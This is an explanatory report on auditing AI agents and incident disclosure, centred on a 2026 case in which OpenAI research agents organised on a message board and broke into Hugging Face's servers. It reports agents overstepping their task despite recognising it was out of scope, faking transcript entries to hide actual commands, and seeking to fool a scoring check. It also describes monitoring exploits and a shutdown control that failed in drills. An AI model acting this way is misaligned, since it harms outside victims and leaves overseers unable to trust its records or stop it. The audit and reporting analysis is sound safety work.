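| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to suspect its own agents |
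| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models carried out the attack |
| 29 July | OpenAI and the outside researchers agree on the terms of an inquiry |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the researchers publish their reports |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's 26 August technical report. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By then the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

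### The terms of the inquiry

The outside researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They set out their terms in the joint report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI first invited them for two days and later asked them back twice. They agreed to answer seven questions:

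1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The researchers could interview its staff and request data, but they couldn't search its systems themselves or query the internal research model that caused most of the damage. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, so its own researchers couldn't use it either.

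OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version. A statement at the top of the published report says that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the researchers changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. They admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some judgement calls in the drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

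METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave it free credits that METR estimated were worth about $400,000, or around $300 for each transcript (a single agent's trace). Without counting anyone's time, the credits cost about as much as Brundage and colleagues' estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit. OpenAI also controlled how fast the researchers could work by limiting their AI processing. By the last visit, it had raised that limit to ten times the original level.

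### How three people examined 1,300 transcripts

The researchers' two main sources were a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Even at a million tokens each, the transcripts would take one person more than 30 years to read full-time at an ordinary speed.

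The researchers gave most of the transcript reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. In each of twelve sweeps, Sol searched every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents, and rated what it found from 1 to 5 for importance. Another agent read the highest-rated examples and a random selection of the others, then wrote a summary. The researchers checked what they could by hand, but the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

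Some of that analysis was wrong. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It was one of the two models in the attack, so the researchers couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose. Using a different company's model for some of the sweeps would have reduced this risk, though OpenAI might have objected to sending that model the transcripts.

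The researchers also tested whether they had all the relevant transcripts. They took 100 random messages from the board and had an agent search for the sender of each one. The agent found the exact action behind 93 messages and the probable sender of six more. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for 93 out of 100 is roughly 86% to 97%, which is consistent with the researchers' estimate that they had a little over 90% of the activity.

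### What they found, and how sure they were

Wijk and colleagues don't use a formal scale of confidence, so the last column below paraphrases their wording.

| Finding | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the main message board | A search of OpenAI's transcripts for the board's address | High; these agents probably account for well over 95% of the board's activity |
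| They posted more than 70,000 messages and files | A copy of the board | Fairly high; agents also used other channels, and might have altered the board |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Sol's classification of the transcripts | A rough figure |
| Most wanted to learn how the test was scored | Sol's classification of 100 agents' reasoning | Tentative; the researchers had no time to check it in detail |
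| About 7% of the transcripts contain commands or results that agents had faked | At least 96 transcripts with clear evidence | Confident that it happened; the true share is probably higher |
| Agents rarely tried to hide from people | Sol's searches for deception | Low; the searches could have missed stronger cases |

The agents developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. All the cases the researchers found were small tests, such as replacing one harmless word of output with another. Still, the faked entries matter for every audit that relies on traces, because the commands in a trace are better evidence than the reasoning text only if the agent can't interfere with the recording. An earlier search for deception had missed the faked entries, and the researchers discovered them only on their third visit.

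Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A few declined to take part or limited what they did. Sol found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none tried to.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test, but Wijk and colleagues think most were more interested in the scoring system. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flags, so they didn't need to steal them. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected a second check, in which a model would read their transcripts to see whether they had used the intended weakness. The benchmark's developers estimate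 that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks therefore looked for a way to fool the check, and hoped that records on Hugging Face would reveal how it worked. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

This explanation is more convincing than the idea that the agents were simply looking for answers, but the two motives overlapped. Of the 100 agents that Sol classified, 97 showed interest in the scoring system and 89 in solutions or other agents' past attempts. Sol classified the scoring system as the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or past attempts as the main motive for about 30. All 100 had joined the attack during its busiest hour, so they may not represent the agents that started it. The search for Hugging Face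 credentials seems to have begun with an agent that was trying to get a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test.

### How OpenAI's account compares

METR and Redwood wrote one report together, although *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) refers to two independent research firms. The useful comparison is therefore between their joint report and OpenAI's.

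Both reports attribute the attack mainly to the internal research model. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents involved ran on this model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The reports also give much the same order of events from 8 July onwards. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers got their transcripts from OpenAI, and OpenAI drew on their findings when it wrote its own report. Hugging Face's records are a better check because a different company kept them.

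The reports differ most in the period they cover. OpenAI traces the behaviour back to May and describes it as a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The outside researchers examined almost nothing from before 7 July. OpenAI also gives more weight than the researchers do to one motive, the agents' belief that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. OpenAI counts 14 credentials found on 10 July, whereas Wijk and colleagues mention two that worked. The figures may count different things, but the researchers couldn't reconcile them because they hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication.

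Only OpenAI describes the warnings it missed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on them. In June, the staff who investigated the alert had already connected it with an improvised message board. Yet OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand its significance. The most important question about the company's conduct is probably why the information didn't reach them, and the outside researchers had no mandate to ask it. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these facts, but the public has only the company's own account of how the failure happened.

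### What the terms allowed, and what they ruled out

In only six days, the inquiry showed that agents meant to be isolated had organised themselves on a large scale, tampered with their own records, and mostly carried on after recognising that the attack was out of bounds. An outsider could not have confirmed any of this from OpenAI's public statements alone.

The investigation nearly established much less. For the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On 3 August they proposed a broader set but offered to continue without it if they could state the limitation. OpenAI chose to continue because assembling the data would take too long. The researchers' next draft warned that they probably had only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated their analysis, put the share at roughly 30%, and invited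 them back to examine about 1,200 transcripts. If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, its report would have drawn on less than a third of the evidence and omitted the faked entries. The researchers' right to describe missing evidence was one of the most valuable terms in the agreement.

The terms excluded the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and investigation, its plans to prevent a repeat, and the cause of the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR had called for independent investigators to look for the cause in training, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, and to assess whether the developer's remedies would work. METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

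According to OpenAI, the research model had trained during the period when agents could use the first message board and reach the internet through the package server, so training could have rewarded the model for doing both. OpenAI had also trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. To test whether training explains the model's behavior, investigators would need checkpoints from before and after May, and the rewards the model received for runs in which it used the board. In the published report, OpenAI redacted some of the context about the model's training.

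A fuller inquiry would also need access to the model. Locking it away was sensible, but OpenAI could have restored a copy on machines with no outside connection. The researchers could then have replayed the decision to join the attack, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, and changed one thing at a time. If agents stopped joining when told that nobody would check their transcripts, this would support the researchers' view of the motive far better than a classification of reasoning text. If they kept joining, pressure from other agents might matter more.

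Finally, fuller inquiries need to give the company less control. Investigators should be able to search its records directly, including staff messages about the June alert. The company could still ask for redactions to protect security or trade secrets, but someone else should settle disputes over them. A pooled fund could pay for the credits.

### Steps for any inquiry

Once any agents still causing harm have been stopped, the first step is to preserve the records by copying the affected systems before anyone repairs them. OpenAI says that it preserved the compromised server's storage on 5 July. The replacement started empty, and the outside researchers saw only one transcript from before the change. A fuller inquiry would have asked for the preserved storage. The researchers' copy of the later message board dates from 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator rights over the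 server that hosted the board. The researchers think it unlikely that agents altered the messages, but an earlier copy, stored where no agent could reach it, would have settled whether they did. Investigators should also ask other affected companies to keep their logs, since many companies delete them routinely.

Next, investigators need a reliable timeline. OpenAI's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The researchers found moments when an agent had looked up the time and used them to estimate when the actions in between happened. When they tested this method on about 139,000 known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the actual time, although the worst was wrong by nine hours. Investigators wouldn't need to make these estimates if the company recorded the time of every action.

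The timeline should also include when staff learned of each event. As with AISI's July exercise, OpenAI's response looks fast only if measured from the last alert. OpenAI began containing the agents within a day of the alert on 19 July, but that alert came eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and 22 days after the alert in June.

Investigators should record what an agent did separately from why it seems to have done it. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's private code and labelled it as routine diagnostics. Hugging Face can confirm the proposal and its label from its own records, but the agent's intent to fool a person is an inference, though a strong one. Sol's summary of this episode did not make clear that the act was deceptive. A second review by Sol suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because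 other agents had approved the change. People should therefore read the original record of any act that the report treats as serious, and leave the motive open if the evidence supports more than one.

The last step is to look for other victims. OpenAI found that its agents had used an account at a company it calls Organization 1 to store stolen material. They had also broken into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base for the attack, although Modal says its own platform was not compromised. The victims also include the people whose credentials the agents used and the owners of the private datasets they copied. Wijk and colleagues searched for other organisations that the agents had hacked on their way to Hugging Face and found no major ones apart from OpenAI. Any attacks the agents made for other reasons were outside the scope of their investigation.

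To find victims, investigators can list every outside address, account and credential that appears in the traces and network records, then ask each owner to search their own logs. OpenAI and Hugging Face confirmed their connection in much this way. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised two of them as credentials it had already replaced after the attack. Hugging Face had also seen the name of OpenAI's package server and the Organization 1 account in its own investigation.

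Investigators have to examine the period before the main attack as well. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run used six exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July breach, but an inquiry limited to July would have missed the May incident.

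## Grading findings and writing the report

By the end of the fieldwork, the auditor of the update agent has a long list of observations, such as that the agent's account could write to the firewall logs. To turn an observation into a finding, the auditor shows which rule was broken, what the evidence is, why it happened and what harm could follow. The auditor then grades the findings, decides how they affect the company's claims, and writes a report, parts of which the company may want to keep private.

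### The parts of a finding

A complete finding has six parts. The table shows them for the write access and for a second invented problem, a shutdown control that failed in 2 of 20 drills.

| Part | Unneeded write access | Failed shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | An agent's account has only the permissions its job needs | Staff can stop the agent within ten minutes |
| Condition observed | From 3 March to 12 May, the account could change and delete firewall logs | In 2 of 20 unannounced drills, the agent was still running commands after ten minutes |
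| Evidence | Permission records; the auditor logged in with the account and deleted a decoy log | The network's timed record of the agent's commands |
| Cause | An engineer copied an administrator's settings, and nobody reviewed them | A scheduled job restarted the agent after staff had stopped it |
| Consequence | Anyone who can send the agent a request could have it erase the signs of a break-in | The agent could keep damaging machines while staff believe it has stopped |
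| Developer's response | Accepts the finding and removed the permission on 12 May | Disputes one drill, which took place during planned maintenance |

The cause of a problem affects whether a repair will last. If the engineer copied the same settings to other agents, removing one permission from one account would leave those agents unchanged. When the auditor can't establish the cause in the time available, they should say so in the report instead of guessing.

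Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. In the shutdown example, the auditor should check the maintenance records and, if the company is right, add that fact to the finding. The drill would still count as a failure, because the agent also runs during maintenance.

### Four separate grades

Readers can't tell from a single grade such as "high risk" whether the harm would be severe, frequent or merely well documented. An auditor can instead grade each finding on four axes. The boundaries below are one reasonable choice, and the auditor should decide on them before seeing any findings.

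| Axis | Question | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad would the harm be? | Minor: staff could undo it within a day. Serious: lasting loss, or harm to outsiders. Critical: deaths, enormous losses, or agents that nobody can stop |
| Likelihood | How often would the harm occur if nothing changed? | Low: less than once in ten years. Medium: between that and once a year. High: more than once a year |
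| Confidence | How good is the evidence? | Low: one person's account, or an AI tool's unchecked judgement. Medium: one reliable record. High: the auditor reproduced the problem, or separate records agree |
| Status | Is the problem still live? | Open; fixed according to the company; fixed and verified |

Severity and likelihood can vary independently. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in software, says a bug's severity affects how much it would hurt users but not how likely attackers are to find it. Some companies multiply severity by likelihood to get one score. If each is graded from 1 to 5, a trivial fault that happens every day would score 5, the same as a catastrophe that might happen once in a century.

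Weak evidence shouldn't lower the severity grade either. If one engineer says that agents can reach the controls of a power station, the auditor should record a critical finding with low confidence and investigate it first. If the auditor marked it down to "serious" because nobody had confirmed it, it would rank behind problems that matter much less.

Auditors need the status axis because companies often repair a problem before the report appears. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring agents. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, and a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI later said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but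 the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. On the scale above, those problems are "fixed according to the company", because an auditor who recorded them simply as "fixed" would be vouching for repairs that no outsider had tested.

### Grading the two findings

Applied to the update agent, the four axes give these results:

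| | Unneeded write access | Failed shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Serious | Serious |
| Likelihood | Medium, from a rough estimate | Medium, possibly high |
| Confidence | High that the permission existed | High that two drills failed; medium for the failure rate |
| Status | Fixed and verified | Open |

The write access didn't vary between runs, so one successful test was enough to prove it. Estimating how often somebody would have exploited it is harder. Suppose the agent deletes the logs in 30% of runs when a request tells it to, and the company's security team expects one such request every two years. The harm would then occur 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 times a year, or about once every seven years. But the request rate is little more than an informed guess, and the auditor should say so next to the grade. The auditor has tried again to delete a decoy log and failed, which verifies the repair.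 Somebody still has to check whether anyone used the permission during the ten weeks it existed, since removing it doesn't restore deleted logs.

The shutdown control fails only some of the time, so the number of drills matters. It failed in two of 20 drills, a rate of 10%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 3% to 30%. If staff need to stop the agent four times a year outside drills, a 10% rate would mean about one failure every two and a half years, but the interval allows anything from one every nine years to slightly more than one a year. The upper end would make the likelihood high.

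The company should repair the shutdown control first because the other problem is no longer active. Another 20 drills would be a poor way to verify the repair, because all 20 would succeed about 12% of the time even if the company changed nothing. The auditor would learn more by stopping the agent just before the scheduled job runs, which recreates the cause of the failure, and checking that it stays stopped.

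Findings can also be more serious together than separately. While both problems existed, an insider could have told the agent to delete the logs, and staff might have been unable to stop it. The auditor should therefore review all the findings together before finalizing the grades.

### What an auditor can conclude

Customers and directors want to know whether the company's claims are true, and they can't learn that from a list of graded findings. Auditors have a few standard forms of conclusion for answering that question.

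| Conclusion | What the auditor might write | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, the claim is correct in all important respects" | The auditor has enough evidence, of several kinds, to make an important error unlikely |
| Limited assurance | "Nothing we saw leads us to believe that the claim is wrong" | The auditor did less work, such as reading documents, interviewing staff and running a few tests |
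| Qualified conclusion | "The claim is correct, except that the update agent could delete firewall logs until 12 May" | The auditor found a specific error or gap that leaves the rest of the claim standing |
| Refusal to conclude | "We could not obtain enough evidence to reach a conclusion" | The missing evidence could change the answer to the whole question |

"Reasonable" and "limited" assurance describe how much work supports the auditor's conclusion, so an auditor can give a qualified conclusion with either. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute.

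Suppose the company claims that its agents have only the permissions they need. If the auditor checked 400 accounts and found a problem only with the update agent's, a qualified conclusion noting that exception would be fair. A qualified conclusion is harder to justify for the company's other claim, that staff can stop the agent within ten minutes, because people rely on a shutdown control when other safeguards have failed, and this one may fail one time in ten. The auditor should reject that claim outright, a fifth option that accountants call an adverse conclusion.

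If a company's traces would contradict its claim, the company is better off if the auditor reports being unable to reach a conclusion. The report should therefore explain who caused the gap in the evidence. It is mildly concerning if the company deleted the traces under its ordinary 30-day rule, and much more concerning if the company still has them and refuses to hand them over.

#### Why "no problems found" doesn't mean "safe"

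An auditor who reports "no problems found" is describing the results of a search. The statement can be as true after two days of reading policies as after four months of tests, and it would be true even if the auditor never looked. Calling an agent safe goes further, because it predicts how the agent will behave in work it hasn't yet done, under conditions that may change.

Grading findings also involves deciding how much risk is acceptable. If 300 clean runs show that the update agent probably deletes logs in less than 1% of jobs, that might satisfy a small office but not a hospital. The auditor can supply the figure, but somebody responsible for the consequences has to decide whether it is low enough.

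A more useful statement would be: "In 300 runs of version 4.2 in May, with the company's usual tools and safeguards, we saw no deletion of logs. We did not test requests from other agents." A reader can tell from this what the auditor did, and that a new version or a second agent would need further testing. METR and Redwood stated a similar limit when they said they had assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it existed on and before 21 July, and that OpenAI was expanding it during their visit.

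### What the report has to contain

California's AB 1405 prescribes the contents of reports on covered AI audits. According to Mondaq, each must include:

- the scope and objectives
- the results and supporting documentation
- remediation measures for any deficiencies
- a description of whether the company followed its internal safety standards
- a description of the audit's limitations
- a signed and dated compliance statement

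The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) analyses an earlier version of the bill, which did not list limitations or internal safety standards. Both are sensible additions, especially the limitations, for the reasons above. But the signed "compliance statement" could mislead customers into thinking the auditor has certified that the company complies with the law. In the earlier version, the auditor signed only to certify that the audit was complete, so the auditor should state what the signature covers.

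In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose a checklist that focuses on the circumstances of the audit. They drew it from 25 earlier papers and refined it through expert interviews. An audit card covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The auditors also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout.

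| Item | AB 1405 report | Audit card |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and limitations | Yes | Yes |
| Remedies for problems | Yes | No |
| Whether the company followed its own safety standards | Yes | Not as a separate item |
| Auditors' expertise and background | Not listed, though auditors must give the state register their qualifications | Yes |
| Access, time, computing power and funding | Not listed | Yes |
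| How the company chose and paid the auditor | Not listed | Yes |
| Changes that would make the results obsolete | Not listed | Yes |
| Independent review, and a way to submit corrections | Not listed | Yes |

The two lists complement each other. An AB 1405 report on the update agent would describe the write access and its repair, and an audit card would show that the auditor had only six weeks and never saw the raw logs.

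Staufer and colleagues also examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, some by outside groups and some by the developers themselves. They scored each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. Limitations averaged 1.30 and scope 1.25, but access and resources averaged only 0.35, and the choice and payment of auditors 0.15. None of the 20 gave criteria for when its results would become obsolete. The scores reflect what the reports disclosed, not the quality of the work, and most of the reports concerned models rather than whole companies. Some later reports are more open, such as the one on the Hugging Face incident, which described its terms and its missing evidence at length.

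The checklist takes time to complete, which Staufer and colleagues accept is a burden for small teams, and it can't stop an auditor from lying. Their interviews also suggest that policymakers have little time and tend to read evaluation reports only at a high level. The first page should therefore give the conclusion, the assurance level, the worst open findings and the main limitations, which many of the people who act on the report would otherwise miss.

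### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised that outside evaluators would control their own findings. Dario Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But on 13 October, Reuters cited two people familiar with the private negotiations who said that both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed.

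The companies' main reason is that evaluators working inside them could reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. Technology companies usually bar the firms they work with from sharing such information without consent, and a contract that Reuters saw contained a similar ban. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models operate. OpenAI said it doesn't seek approval over the full text. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

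Evaluators reply that nobody has reason to trust a report the company could have changed. Marc Warner, whose firm Faculty is Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, also pointed to the pressure evaluators face because they depend on the companies for access. The September letter from more than 200 researchers and evaluators calls for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

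Anthropic's distinction between old and new evaluators is understandable, since new ones are more likely to misunderstand something, but a right to comment would be enough to correct their mistakes. A right to approve also lets the company block an accurate report, and it applies to new evaluators, who have the most to lose by objecting.

OpenAI's practice has also been less consistent than its statement suggests. After the summer review of its monitoring, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood had agreed to this and to a term that prevented them from independently disclosing redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future.

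Transluce's November agreement with OpenAI is better in this respect. Transluce has editorial control, and although OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, Transluce can say publicly if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also report which requests for access OpenAI declined. However, it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Under that term, the Hugging Face investigators could have published very little, because an internal research model did most of the damage. Mother Jones objects more generally that OpenAI can dictate different terms to each assessor, which also makes the assessors' reports harder to compare.

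#### What to redact, and for how long

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper from the research organization GovAI, recommends much the same rule as Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, that a company may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. To apply this rule, the auditor can separate the finding from details that would help a thief or a competitor. For the write-access finding, the auditor might state publicly that an agent could delete security records, that it didn't need this permission, and that the auditor has verified the repair. The account name and the wording of the request that triggered the deletion can stay in the private version. The company should never be able to remove the grades, status or number of findings.

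Some details are dangerous to publish only until the company fixes the problem. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* therefore distinguishes security vulnerabilities, which malicious people could exploit and which have a feasible technical fix, from behavioural flaws, which include most of the problems Transluce finds in models. Transluce tells the developer about security vulnerabilities before publishing them. The write access would probably count as a security vulnerability, but a tendency to flatter users would not, since attackers aren't looking to exploit it and it has no specific patch.

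A delay in publication needs a deadline, or the company can extend it by postponing the repair. Project Zero publishes after 90 days even if the vendor has fixed nothing, and it will shorten this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Software vendors told Project Zero that a harsh deadline could push them to fix the bugs it reported before more severe ones reported by others. The same could happen to an AI developer with several auditors. Setting the deadline by severity might help, but Project Zero rejects this for bugs because severity doesn't affect how soon an attacker will find them. A fixed deadline with rare, published exceptions seems better for security findings.

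For embedded assessments, GovAI recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter. A regular schedule also helps because people would notice a missing report.

#### What the board receives

Under Transluce's agreement, the complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, much as Brundage and colleagues propose for audits. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee directly, so managers can't settle every disagreement in their own favour.

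The directors can compare the full report with the public version and see what the company removed. But the public can't tell whether the directors did anything about it, and a board may be reluctant to delay a product that the company needs to sell. The auditor can at least state in the public version how many findings the board received and how serious they were, then check at the next audit what the board did about each one.

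## When the law requires a developer to notify a regulator

A company's board can learn of a serious finding without any public authority being told. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after AI agents break out of their limits. A few laws restrict that freedom, but the American ones mostly cover events that kill or injure people or cause enormous damage. The duties in California and the European Union were in force at the start of December 2026, and those in New York and Illinois begin on 1 January 2027.

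### Four laws compared

All three American laws require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident". New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, partly to bring it closer to California's SB 53, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 repeats much of California's wording. The laws differ most in how quickly the developer must act, as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* show.

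| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that one occurred | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code |
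| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from the public-records law | The new office can make rules | Exempt from the freedom-of-information law | Officials must protect trade secrets |
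| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's deadline comes from terms that the governor and legislature agreed to in December 2025. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) quotes those terms. In Illinois, the audit duty starts a year after the reporting duty (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A developer there could therefore have to report an incident before any auditor has examined the developer.

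California and Illinois also give developers 24 hours to report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The report goes to whichever authority can deal with the danger, such as the police.

In Europe, the AI Act sets the duty and the voluntary code supplies the deadlines, which depend on the type of harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due |
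|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

These periods start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer then updates the authorities at least every four weeks and files a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The deadline for reporting a death is longer than the one for a cyberattack, which can spread to other companies while officials wait for a report.

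The American reports are short. California and New York ask for the date of the incident, a plain statement of what happened, the reasons it qualifies for reporting, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms this for New York. California and Illinois let the developer amend its report later. Officials in both states can share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, so a report that is exempt from public-records requests may still circulate widely within government.

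The penalties for failing to report are limited. California and Illinois require every frontier developer to report, but they can fine only those with revenue above $500 million. For the smallest of these developers, California's maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. A large developer that feared a lawsuit or reputational damage from reporting might find it cheaper to risk the fine than to report.

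### Other duties that may apply

Several older laws written for other purposes can also require disclosure. Public companies in the United States must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, according to CNA, the Singapore news broadcaster. The rule depends on how the incident affects the company's finances, so an agent could seriously harm people outside the company without triggering it. The rule also didn't apply to OpenAI or Anthropic in the summer of 2026, because both were privately held. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October, and the rule would apply to it once listed.

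All 50 US states require companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain personal information, and some also require notice to a regulator. In the EU, a company generally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. These laws would matter if an agent copied patients' records, but not if it deleted firewall logs that contained no personal data.

Operators of critical infrastructure often have their own duty to report incidents. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, an electricity company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. CIRCIA, a 2022 American law, requires reports within 72 hours, but only once its implementing rule takes effect. Both laws place the duty mainly on the organization that suffers the incident. If an AI agent broke into a power company, the company might have to report the break-in without knowing that an agent was responsible,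 while the agent's developer might know but have no duty to report.

The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that deceives customers by concealing known dangers. This power gives companies a reason to avoid false statements, but it doesn't set a deadline for disclosing the dangers. As CNA notes, a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if there was no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors.

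### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm results because a catastrophic risk has materialized.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

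A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion.

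The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) uses the same four categories. The amendment dates from May, two months before the bill became law. Morrison Foerster says New York shares California's definition of catastrophic risk.

The first three categories require harm to have occurred. An agent that escaped from its developer's computers and ran for a month on stolen machines would not meet the third if it injured nobody. The theft of a model's weights would not meet the first if nobody died or was injured. SB 53 uses a second definition to determine which employees can use its whistleblower protections, and that definition includes weight thefts that damage property. An employee responsible for managing such incidents would therefore be protected when raising concerns about a serious danger, even though the company had no duty to report the theft.

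The fourth category is the only one that can apply before anybody suffers harm. For example, the update agent might delete its own traces to hide from its developer that it has given itself new permissions. This is deception against the developer, but the developer must also decide whether it demonstrates a *materially* increased risk of a catastrophe, and two honest companies could easily disagree about that.

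Events during testing can be reportable. The exception for evaluations appears only in the fourth category, deception by the model, and covers only tests designed to elicit it. If a developer tells an agent to try to evade its monitor and the agent succeeds, the result isn't reportable. If the agent evades the monitor during a test of its coding ability, the exception probably doesn't apply. SB 53 also covers harm from a model that the developer is still building or uses only internally. The law doesn't define loss of control, so a company must decide for itself whether an agent that ignored one shutdown command had escaped control or merely malfunctioned.

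The European definition is broader in one respect, because serious harm to property can qualify even if the damage is less than $1 billion. It still mostly covers incidents that lead to harm, so an escape that caused none might fall outside it.

### When the clock starts

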